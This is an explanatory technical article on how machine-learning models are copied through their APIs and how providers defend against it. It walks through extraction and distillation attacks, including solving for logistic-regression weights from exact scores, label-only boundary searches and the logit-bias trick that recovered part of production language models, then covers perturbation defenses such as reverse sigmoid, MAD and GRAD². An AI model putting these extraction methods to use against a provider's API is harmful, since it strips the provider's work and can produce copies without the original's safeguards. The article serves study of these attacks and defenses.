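# Output perturbation and anti-distillation defenses for model APIs

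## How a model is copied through its API

An anti-distillation defense is a change that the provider of a machine-learning model makes to the model's outputs, or to the terms of access to them, so that the outputs are less useful for training a copy. Most commercial models run on the provider's own computers, and customers never receive the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and get back a label, a set of scores or a piece of text. Anyone who collects enough of these replies can train a second model, called the student, to imitate the first, called the teacher. This training is called distillation. Many of these defenses use output perturbation, in which the provider alters what the API returns so that a student learns less from it.

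Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper models, transferring what a large, slow model has learned into a small one that they can afford to run for many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, counts distillation as authorized when it happens inside one company or under a license that permits it, and as unauthorized when the provider forbids it. Model extraction is a wider term that also covers attacks that recover a model's actual parameters through queries.

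Providers object to distillation partly because, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes, it lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the expense of developing them. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three rival laboratories. Providers also object that a copy may not inherit the original's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a student trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that are also useful for cyberattacks, without the refusals that the teacher's developer built in. Both companies have a commercial stake in this argument, and Anthropic offers no measurements to support its claim that copies are unlikely to keep safeguards. The claim is still plausible, because a student learns from the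 replies in its training set, and an attacker who wants mathematics and code has little reason to collect refusals.

### Learning from scores

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It computes a number called a logit for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The API can return only the most probable class (a hard label) or the probabilities for all classes (a soft label).

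Hinton and colleagues explain the difference between hard and soft labels with a photograph of a BMW. A good model will almost never mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times likelier than mistaking it for a carrot. As an invented example, suppose these are the only three classes and the teacher's logits for the photograph are 10, 3 and −2. The probabilities are then about 0.9991, 0.0009 and 0.000006. The hard label is just "BMW". The soft label also shows that the garbage truck is about 150 times as likely as the carrot, so the student learns something about trucks and carrots from a picture that contains neither. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) makes the general point that the knowledge a network acquires in training is contained both in its parameters and in the probability vectors it produces.

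There is a snag. Numbers as small as 0.000006 hardly count in the student's training loss, the error score that training pushes down. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. With $v_i$ for the teacher's logit on class $i$, the softened probability is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(v_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ these are the ordinary probabilities. At $T=5$ the BMW example becomes 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, and the two wrong classes now weigh enough to teach something. The student computes its own softened probabilities $q_i$ from its logits $z_i$ at the same temperature, and training minimizes

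$$L=\alpha\,T^{2}\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log q_i\Big)+(1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\big)$$

The first term is smallest when the student's distribution matches the teacher's. The second is the usual penalty for giving the correct class $c$ a low probability at temperature 1, and it applies only to examples whose correct class is known. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues mostly got their best results with considerably less weight on the second. The factor $T^2$ keeps that balance roughly constant when the temperature changes, because the first term's gradient with respect to the student's logits, $(q_i-p_i)/T$, shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$ as the temperature rises. At very high temperatures, if both sets of logits average zero, this gradient becomes proportional to $z_i-v_i$, so the student in effect copies the teacher's logits one by one.

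An attacker cannot set the teacher's temperature, but can soften its outputs at any temperature if the API returns exact probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The attacker can therefore use the log-probabilities in place of the logits. This works only if the API returns tiny probabilities with enough digits.

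The attacker can also skip the temperature. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, describe a standard attack in which the attacker picks a set of inputs in advance, sends them in random order and trains a clone on the returned probabilities $y$. On each example, the clone's parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\sum_i y_i\,\nabla_\theta \log f(x;\theta)_i$$

where $f(x;\theta)_i$ is the clone's probability for class $i$ on input $x$. Each probability from the API is the weight on one direction of movement. A provider that changes $y$ therefore changes, directly, how the clone's parameters move, and many of the defenses for classifiers exploit exactly this.

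Soft labels can transfer much of what a large network has learned to a smaller one. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected a single number, its bias against answering "3". It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" on other digits. These students had the advantage of training on the teacher's own images. An attacker may have less suitable inputs, so Mazeika and colleagues consider attackers whose queries resemble the provider's training data and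 attackers whose queries do not.

### Learning from text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. APIs usually return only the text, but some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of these values, for a few candidate tokens.

Text is enough. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes how researchers went from soft labels to training on whole generated sequences, and then to training on written-out reasoning. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on example inputs and outputs. The attacker sends queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$, stores the teacher's responses $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and trains the student $S$ to minimize the loss that *Protecting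 Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives as

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_S\big(r_i^{(t)}\mid q_i,\,r_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

At every position $t$ of every response, the loss penalizes the student for giving a low probability to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and the text so far. This is the classifier's loss with a hard label in place of the soft one. Each token carries less information than a full distribution would, but a 500-token reply supplies 500 training positions. An attacker who asks the same question repeatedly can also estimate the teacher's probabilities from how often each token appears.

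The most sought-after text is the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 0.76% of them before tuning, 3.43% after training on questions with bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on the reasoning that three commercial models returned. The untuned score is so low that part of the gain probably comes from learning to write out a solution in a form the grader accepts. The advantage was much smaller on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, where the model solved 11.25% after training on bare answers and 12% to 16% after training on reasoning. The value of a trace therefore depends a good deal on the task and on how much the model being trained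 can learn from it.

OpenAI notes that a student can also learn from a teacher's judgments about which answers are better. Anthropic reports prompts that had Claude grade answers against a rubric. The grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many answers and gets a reward for the good ones.

### Where a provider can intervene

A provider can act against copying at several points in a request. Before the teacher computes anything, the provider decides who may send queries and how often, and a cap or a price limits the attacker's query budget, the number of calls they can make. The provider may also have trained the teacher further so that its answers stay useful to readers but make poor training data. While the teacher writes, the provider controls the sampling rule and can steer it toward tokens with little training value. Once an answer exists, software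 can shift its probabilities, paraphrase it, or occasionally replace it with a wrong one. Finally, the provider chooses how much to send, such as the top label without the probabilities or the answer without the reasoning. Watermarks and traffic monitoring are a different kind of defense, because they help a provider detect copying but don't make the outputs harder to learn from.

The provider does not know which model the attacker is training, so a defense that must anticipate how that model will react uses a proxy student, a model of the provider's own that stands in for the unknown one. The provider also may not know who the attackers are. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) treats a distillation query as indistinguishable from a legitimate one. Anthropic is more hopeful about detecting large campaigns, in which hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of one prompt tens of thousands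 of times, but it concedes that such a prompt may look benign on its own. Unless the provider has already spotted the pattern, honest customers receive the altered outputs too.

### Measuring a defense

Every defense therefore needs two measurements. One is the student's loss of accuracy: train one student on the undefended outputs and another, from the same starting point and with the same settings, on the defended ones, and compare their test scores. The other is the utility cost, what honest users lose. Jiang defines both as ratios, with $S$ for the score on a benchmark:

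$$\mathrm{DE}=\frac{S(\text{student, defended})}{S(\text{student, undefended})}\qquad \mathrm{DC}=1-\frac{S(\text{teacher, defended})}{S(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

DE stands for distillation effectiveness, and a defender wants it low. DC, distillation cost, should stay near 0.

DE has to be read together with DC. An API that ignored its input and returned one of ten classes at random would teach a student nothing, but nobody would have a reason to use it. One of Jiang's experiments comes close to this. Jiang stripped the reasoning from the replies of a 14-billion-parameter teacher and trained a smaller student on what remained. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the student's accuracy fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, a DE of 0.46, which on its own would suggest a strong defense. But the accuracy of the teacher's own replies fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, a DC of 0.84, so the student ended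 up more accurate than the API it had learned from. The teacher's score should not have changed if the final answers were left intact, so the stripping procedure probably lost many of them.

Another limitation of DE is that it compares two distilled students without accounting for how good the student was before distillation. Jiang started from a model that was already capable. With such a student, a DE near 1 can mean either that the defense failed or that there was little to learn from the teacher. The student's score before distillation distinguishes the two cases.

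A defense can harm users without changing the model's accuracy. Suppose a classifier's true probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the defended API returns 0.60, 0.08 and 0.32. The top class is the same, so the error rate does not change, but a customer who acts only on confidence above 0.8 can no longer use the prediction. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also track the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities, which is 0.6 here. For text, Allouah and colleagues grade whether a reader can still check the reasoning steps, and they account for the extra time the defended teacher needs to write.

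The result of testing a defense also depends on whether the student standing in for the attacker is passive or adaptive. A passive student trains on the returned outputs unchanged. An adaptive student's owner knows or suspects the defense and works around it by filtering the data, giving more weight to useful examples, repairing damaged text or training further afterwards, such as with RL. If a provider corrupts 30% of its mathematics answers, a passive student learns from all of them, while an adaptive student's owner can check the answers with a solver and keep the correct 70%. Jiang tests only passive students and argues that a defense that fails against them will also fail against stronger attackers. This is right, because a stronger attacker can always train passively too, but a defense that succeeds against a passive student may still fail against an adaptive one. Allouah and colleagues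 let their adaptive student only reweight outputs it already has, so they present the leakage they find as a minimum. Formal threat models also set how many queries and how much data the attacker has.

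## Returning fewer and coarser scores

The simplest defense is to return less information. A provider can round its probabilities to two or three decimals, return only the few largest (top-k truncation), or return only the winning label. These methods need no proxy student and no theory of how the attacker trains, and they add almost nothing to the provider's computing bill. Commercial APIs have used them for years. In 2022, Mazeika and colleagues reported that the OpenAI API returned 2% of the probabilities its model had computed, and that the AI21 Studio API returned 0.03%.

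### Solving for a model from exact scores

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much exact scores give away. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a two-class classifier that multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}$$

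An attacker who sees the exact value of $f(x)$ can undo the conversion, because

$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

The left side is the logit, a single number here because there are only two classes. The right side has $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and $\beta$. Each query gives the attacker one linear equation in those unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough to recover the whole model, as long as no equation follows from the others.

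An invented model has one feature $x$ and computes the logit $wx+\beta$. The attacker sends $x=0$ and gets 0.2688, then sends $x=1$ and gets 0.7312. The logits are −1.001 and 1.001. The first equals $\beta$ and the second equals $w+\beta$, so $w$ is about 2.00 and two queries are enough to copy the model.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions they had trained on public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries at the time, so the average copy would have cost about two cents. The researchers also attacked Amazon's live service, using models trained in their own accounts. They copied a handwritten-digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

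Neural networks have no such simple solution, but an attacker can search for parameters that reproduce the returned scores. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 4,450 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.89% of test inputs. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) gives a general range of one to four queries per parameter and notes that the attacker must know the model's architecture. At that rate, a language model with 3 billion parameters would take at least 3 billion queries, even if the search worked at that size. Equation solving is therefore a threat to small models, while the scores from large models matter mainly as training data for a student model.

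### What rounding removes

Rounding makes the attacker's equations less accurate, especially for scores near 0 and 1. If the API returns 0.73 instead of 0.7312, the logit moves only from 1.001 to 0.995, and in the one-feature example the attacker recovers a weight of 1.99 instead of 2.00. A reported 0.73 can stand for any logit between 0.97 and 1.02, while a reported 0.99 can stand for any logit between 4.18 and 5.29. If the API returns 1.00 instead of 0.997, the attacker can't compute a finite logit and learns only that the true one is at least 5.29.

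But the attacker picks the inputs and can favor those that score in the middle of the range. Sending more than $d+1$ queries also helps, because the rounding errors partly cancel.

Tramèr and colleagues tested their model extraction attack on multiclass logistic regressions whose class probabilities were rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, so the five-decimal rounding already used by BigML, a prediction service, offered no protection against it. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone.

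Rounding worked better for some decision trees, which sort an input through a series of yes-or-no or multiple-choice splits until it reaches a leaf with a fixed answer and confidence. The attack on trees uses the confidence value to identify the leaf. The attacker changes one feature at a time and watches for the confidence to change, which reveals where the tree splits. Rounding gives different leaves the same confidence, so the attacker misses splits. Rounding to three or four decimals crippled the attack on most of the classification trees, although the attack on two of them kept working until the researchers rounded to two decimals. Rounding the confidence did nothing to protect trees that predict a quantity such as a price, because the predicted number itself identifies the leaf.

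Rounding to two decimals turns the probabilities for the BMW photograph in the previous section into 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00. This removes everything the soft label revealed about trucks and carrots and leaves the student with a hard label. When a classifier is confident about most inputs, rounding to two decimals is close to returning labels alone, and its effectiveness against distillation depends on how well a student can learn from labels.

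### Copying from labels alone

An attacker who sees only labels can still locate the boundary between classes. Given one input that the API labels positive and another that it labels negative, the attacker can query the midpoint, keep the half of the segment on which the label changes, and repeat. Twenty queries locate the crossing point to within about a millionth of the original distance. At the boundary of a logistic regression, $w\cdot x+\beta=0$, so each crossing point again gives an equation in $w$ and $\beta$. These equations fix the weights only up to a common factor, since doubling $w$ and $\beta$ changes no label. The copy therefore makes the same decisions as the original but does not reproduce its probabilities.

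On two-class models this search, devised by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, took Tramèr and colleagues about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. They also tried a method in which the attacker trains a rough copy, asks the API to label the inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, that copy agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. For multiclass regressions the label-only attack needed about 26,000 queries. Returning only labels made copying much more expensive, at least for small neural networks, which took 108,200 queries to reach 99.16% agreement on test data. Those queries would cost $54 at Google's price, and the researchers doubted that pushing the accuracy higher would be cheaper than paying for predictions.

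*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) attacks much larger image classifiers. The attacker sees only labels and has none of the teacher's training images, so a network called a generator makes the query images. The attacker trains the generator against a discriminator, a network that tries to tell generated images from a collection of substitute images. The generator thus learns to make images that look roughly like the substitutes.

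Looking plausible is not enough. If nearly all the generated images get the label "ship", the student learns nothing about frogs. With full access to the teacher, the attacker could compute how to alter the images so that they covered more classes, but an API does not expose the calculations that this needs. Sanyal and colleagues used the half-trained student in the teacher's place. If $\alpha_j$ is the student's average probability for class $j$ over a batch of generated images, the generator's training includes the penalty

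$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=\sum_j \alpha_j\log\alpha_j$$

With ten classes, the penalty is 0 when every image falls in one class and −2.30 when the classes are equally common, so minimizing it spreads the images across the classes. Training then alternates between the generator and the student, and the student trains on the teacher's labels for each new batch. Adding the penalty raised the student's accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

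The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The teacher classified 95.59% of the test images correctly. The table gives the student's accuracy for three kinds of substitute images, with labels alone and with full probabilities.

| Substitute images | Labels only | Full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |
| Photographs from 10 other classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
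| Photographs from 40 other classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |

Withholding the probabilities has a DE ratio (defined in the previous section) of 0.98 against the attacker with 40 classes of photographs, which is almost no protection, and 0.93 against the attacker with only triangles, rectangles and ellipses. These figures slightly overstate the protection, because the students with full probabilities had 20 million queries and the label-only students had about 8 million. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, the label-only student stopped improving before 8 million queries, so the extra queries probably account for only a small part of the gap.

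Eight million queries is 160 times the number of images in the CIFAR-10 training set, and would cost $4,000 at the 2016 price. That is a real obstacle, but the number of queries needed has been falling quickly. An earlier label-only method needed 4 billion. Its student reached 50.18% accuracy, while Sanyal and colleagues' student reached 85.92% against the same teacher. The attack is weaker when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the teacher had 78.52% accuracy. A student trained from random shapes reached 43.56%, and one trained with CIFAR-10 photographs instead reached 72.83%. An attacker with a good stock of unlabeled photographs can also use them directly as queries, as methods such as Black-Box Dissector do.

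### How token bias undid top-k truncation

Language models made truncation unavoidable, because a full output would contain about 100,000 probabilities for every token. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most probable tokens. It also offered an option called logit bias, which adds a number set by the caller to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. According to OpenAI, a bias of −100 usually blocks the token and 100 forces the model to choose it. Customers use the option to ban words or restrict the model to a list of permitted answers.

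The two features together gave away far more than five probabilities. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak at about the same time. The attacker adds a bias $B$ to some obscure token $i$, large enough to lift it into the top five beside the token $R$ that would ordinarily come first. The API then returns log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$ for both. The softmax has subtracted the same constant from each, so the difference between the original logits is

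$$z_R-z_i=y_R-y_i+B$$

Suppose the obscure token's logit is 15 below the leader's, which makes it about three ten-millionths as likely, and the attacker adds a bias of 20. The token's logit is now 5 above the leader's, and the API returns log-probabilities of roughly −0.007 for the token and −5.007 for the leader. Subtracting the token's log-probability from the leader's gives −5, and adding the bias of 20 recovers the original gap of 15. Each call can lift four tokens, while the leader takes the fifth place and serves as the reference. An attacker therefore needs 25,000 calls to cover a vocabulary of 100,000 and recover the whole distribution for one position in one text.

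With enough of these distributions, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, up to an unknown linear transformation, for under $20. They describe this as the first attack to extract precise information about a deployed transformer.

Shortening the list further would not have stopped them. Suppose an API reports only the top token's probability and allows callers nothing more than lowering a token's logit by 1. Lowering token $t$ frees a little probability for the other tokens, and the top token's share rises from $p$ to $p'$. The attacker can then calculate

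$$p_t=\frac{1-p/p'}{1-1/e}$$

If the top token's probability goes from 0.6000 to 0.6196, token $t$ had a probability of 0.05. If token $t$ had a probability of one in ten million, the top token's probability would change only in the eighth decimal place, so rounding would help hide the change. Carlini and colleagues found that this method recovered logits to about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 bits using five log-probabilities.

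An attacker can still recover logits from an API that returns no log-probabilities if it accepts a logit bias. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model outputs it, and the bias needed equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the API returned five log-probabilities.

Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full distribution from an API that doesn't offer logit bias, but thought that removing it could make the API seriously less useful. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which keeps some of its uses, or refusing any request that combines logit bias with log-probabilities. They also considered adding noise to the logits, which would somewhat reduce the quality of the model's answers.

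OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the disclosure. Carlini and colleagues do not specify Google's changes, but users complained about OpenAI's on its developer forum. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user noticed that from March 3, 2024, the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user found that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top 5.

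OpenAI returned more scores than before but removed the caller's power to choose which tokens the scores covered. That makes sense as protection for the model's parameters, but it does little against distillation and may have helped it. The bias trick was never a good way to collect training data, because at 25,000 calls per position, a 500-token reply would take 12.5 million calls. Finlayson and colleagues' shortcut reduced this to about 800 calls per position after a large initial set of calls, but that is still 400,000 calls for one reply. An ordinary request with 20 log-probabilities per token gives a student most of the useful part of the soft label at every position in a single call.

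### Which models still return log-probabilities

OpenAI still offers log-probabilities, though not for every model. According to its API reference page *Create chat completion*, the parameters a caller can use depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for 20 log-probabilities per token from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model released in April 2025.

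OpenAI's reasoning models are more restricted. Microsoft, which sells access to them through its Azure cloud, lists log-probabilities, logit bias and temperature among the features they do not support, so neither the scores nor the bias search is available. A user who tested GPT-5's chat version, which is not a reasoning model, reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it accepted logit bias but not log-probabilities.

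These records cover the GPT-5 generation, and later models may differ. Microsoft's documentation presents the missing scores as a matter of what the models technically support and doesn't mention copying, so it would be a stretch to call their absence an anti-distillation measure. Whatever the motive, a student imitating one of these reasoning models has to learn from text.

### The cost to honest users

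Mild rounding does little harm to most customers. Rounding to two decimals changes a score by at most 0.005, which hardly matters to someone who acts on anything above 0.8. Rounding does much more harm when the scores of interest are very small. A bank that screens a million payments for fraud may want to inspect the thousand most suspicious, but it can't rank two payments whose true scores of 0.004 and 0.0004 both come back as 0.00.

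Returning only labels limits customers more than returning fewer or coarser scores does. A customer can no longer send the doubtful cases to a person and automate the rest, because the API no longer shows which cases are doubtful. The customer also can't check calibration, meaning whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

A language model's customer can recover some of the withheld probability information by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. For a true probability of 80%, a hundred calls give an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, at a hundred times the price. If the model writes a long reasoning trace before each answer, the customer pays for a hundred traces. An attacker distilling from text doesn't need to do this, since the student trains directly on each reply. Withholding a language model's log-probabilities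 can therefore hurt a careful customer more than it hurts the attacker.

OpenAI's 2024 change affected a narrower group. The user who reported it had been putting a bias of 100 on a few tokens so that the returned log-probabilities would cover only those. Someone classifying support tickets could do this with the category names and read the model's confidence in each. After the change, a category outside the top 20 had no score, and in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* users were still asking one another for a workaround. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI had imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped callers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt in the reply. Researchers had used that combination to measure the probability the model assigned to a text of their choosing, which is a standard way to evaluate language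 models.

Returning fewer scores also makes outside scrutiny harder. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a full set of probabilities works as a signature for the model that produced it. In their test, an output from one saved version of a small open model matched that version but not those saved just before and just after it in training. An auditor could use this test to catch a provider that quietly swaps models or sells somebody else's open model as its own. The researchers argued that these benefits outweighed the harm to providers, since knowing the size of a model's internal layers does not help a rival build a better one, and they recommended leaving the APIs as they were.

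## Prediction poisoning in classifiers

A provider can also return the full list of probabilities and put errors in it. Defenders look for changes that have little effect on a customer who reads the scores but a large effect on a student model that trains on them. They limit the changes with a budget $\epsilon$, the largest $\ell_1$ distance they allow between the true probabilities $y$ and the returned ones $\tilde y$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.6 means that the API has moved 0.3 of the probability from some classes to others, and the distance can never exceed 2.

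### The reverse-sigmoid layer

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, added one more layer to the end of a classifier. It takes each probability $y_j$ and returns

$$\tilde y_j=N\Big(y_j-\beta\big[s(\gamma\,s^{-1}(y_j))-\tfrac12\big]\Big)$$

where $s(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function and $s^{-1}(y)=\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$ is its inverse. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the change, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $N$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

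The bracket is positive for probabilities above one half and negative below, so the layer lowers the probability of a dominant class and raises the others. For example, with $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$, hypothetical probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.662, 0.167 and 0.172. The top class still leads, but the third class has overtaken the second, so the student learns the wrong order for the less likely classes. The formula also can't be reversed exactly, because two different true probabilities can produce the same output.

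The layer raises or lowers a class's probability by at most $\beta/2$, which is rarely enough to change the top label when one class has most of the probability. The top label can change when no class dominates. For example, before rescaling, a class with probability 0.20 gets 0.27, while a class with probability one in a million gets 0.44.

Lee and colleagues tested the layer on five image datasets and on IMDB, a set of film reviews classified as positive or negative. The attacker had 19,200 queries and trained on the returned scores without modifying them. In the table, agreement is the share of test inputs that the student and teacher label the same way.

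| Data set | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy with the layer | Student's agreement, no defense | Student's agreement with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 93% | 68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 87% | 95% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 73% | 82% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 43% | 48% | 2% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 51% | 62% | 37% |
| IMDB | 81% | 81% | 84% | 60% |

The teacher's accuracy barely changed, but its scores became nearly useless. On MNIST, the scores changed by an average of 0.17 per class, or an $\ell_1$ distance of about 1.7 over the ten classes.

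### Turning the student's gradient

Reverse sigmoid uses no information about how a student learns. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, start from the student's training step, the weighted sum given in the first section. If $g_i=\nabla_\theta\log f(x;\theta)_i$ is the direction for class $i$ and the $g_i$ are the rows of a matrix $G$, the step is $G^\top y$. Orekondy and colleagues choose the returned vector that turns this step as far as possible from its true direction:

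$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\left\|\frac{G^\top\tilde y}{\|G^\top\tilde y\|_2}-\frac{G^\top y}{\|G^\top y\|_2}\right\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\tilde y-y\|_1\le\epsilon$$

$\tilde y$ must also be a valid set of probabilities. Dividing each step by its length leaves only its direction, so the expression equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two steps. The method is called maximizing angular deviation (MAD).

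Orekondy and colleagues compute $G$ on a proxy student, and the proxy that worked best was a network with random parameters that they never trained. They suspect that a network with a high loss gives a clearer signal. The maximum is also hard to find by ordinary optimization, so they use a shortcut. For each class in turn, they work out how far the step would turn if that class had all the probability. They take the class $y^*$ that turns it furthest and mix it with the true answer:

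$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,y^*,\qquad \alpha=\min\Big(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\|y-y^*\|_1}\Big)$$

Suppose a student has only two parameters, and its three class directions are 120 degrees apart: $g_1=(1,0)$, $g_2=(-0.50,0.87)$ and $g_3=(-0.50,-0.87)$. Weighting these by the true probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 gives the step $(0.85,0.05)$, almost straight along $g_1$. Giving class 2 all the probability would turn the step by 116.5 degrees, and giving it to class 3 would turn it by 123.5 degrees, so the method picks class 3. The distance from the true probabilities to $(0,0,1)$ is $0.90+0.08+0.98=1.96$. With a budget of 0.6, $\alpha$ is $0.6/1.96\approx 0.31$, and the API returns 0.62, 0.06 and 0.32. The student's step becomes $(0.44,-0.23)$, about 31 degrees away from the true one.

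Class 1 still has the highest probability here, and class 3 would exceed it only with a budget above about 0.92. If the teacher were completely certain, changing the top label would require a budget above 1. A moderate budget therefore changes the top label mainly on inputs the teacher is unsure about, and the teacher's accuracy on ordinary test images falls only slightly. A variant, MAD-argmax, never changes the top label.

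Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against attackers with 50,000 queries each. The strongest attack was Knockoff Nets, the standard attack from the first section, with queries drawn from a large, unrelated photograph collection. On MNIST, the teacher had 99.4% accuracy and the undefended student 99.1%. MAD cut the student's accuracy to 69.8% while lowering the teacher's by less than one percentage point. On CUB200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the teacher had 80.4% accuracy. MAD cut the student's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the teacher's by 2 points. MAD also distorted the scores less than reverse sigmoid did. It pushed the MNIST student below 80% at an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.95, compared with about 1.5 for reverse sigmoid.

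These are large effects, but the student's steps didn't turn very far. On CIFAR-10, Orekondy and colleagues measured the angle in a case that favored the defender, who knew the student's exact parameters. The average deviation was 4.4 degrees with a budget of 0.1 and 24.9 degrees with a budget of 1.0. A step that is 25 degrees off still covers about 91% of its length in the right direction, so the student still learns, but more slowly. The average angle passed 90 degrees and the student got worse with training only at the maximum budget of 2, which allows the API to return a wholly false answer.

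### Steering toward a chosen direction

MAD is expensive. Computing $G$ takes one backward pass through the proxy for every class, which means 200 passes for each photograph of a bird. Mazeika and colleagues found a cheaper formulation, gradient redirection. Instead of turning the step away from its true direction, they push it toward a direction $z$ that the defender chooses in advance:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\langle G^\top\tilde y,\,z\rangle=\max_{\tilde y}\;\sum_i\tilde y_i\,c_i,\qquad c_i=g_i\cdot z$$

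The constraints stay the same, but each class now has a fixed value $c_i$, which measures how far a unit of probability on that class pushes the student along $z$. The best solution moves $\epsilon/2$ of the probability to the class with the highest value, taking it from the class with the lowest value and then from the next lowest if the first runs out. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this is optimal within the budget. Sorting the classes is the slowest step.

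In the two-parameter example, the defender could choose the exact opposite of the true step as $z$. The values are then about −0.85 for class 1, 0.38 for class 2 and 0.47 for class 3. With a budget of 0.6, the API moves 0.30 of the probability from class 1 to class 3 and returns 0.60, 0.08 and 0.32. This shrinks the component of the student's step along the true direction to 45% of its original length. MAD leaves 50% with the same budget because its mixing also takes a little probability from class 2, which helps the student.

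The defender needs only the list of values $c$, not the whole matrix $G$. Double backpropagation computes this list by differentiating through the first backward pass. It takes about as much compute as three extra forward passes through the proxy, regardless of the number of classes. This matters for language models, where every token in the vocabulary is a class. Antidistillation sampling later applied the same gradient idea to them.

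The full defense, GRAD², differs from MAD in two more ways. It uses the same $z$, a vector of ones, for every query, so that the effects of perturbing thousands of examples add up rather than cancel. It also trains the proxy on the attacker's queries, with the teacher's answers as labels, and stops after ten passes through the data. In the table, the attacker's queries resemble the teacher's training images. The budgets are either a loss of one percentage point in the teacher's accuracy or an average $\ell_1$ distance of 0.5.

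| Data set | Teacher | Student, no defense | MAD, 1 point | GRAD², 1 point | MAD, $\ell_1$ 0.5 | GRAD², $\ell_1$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 91.0% | 87.4% | 83.6% | 90.5% | 84.5% |
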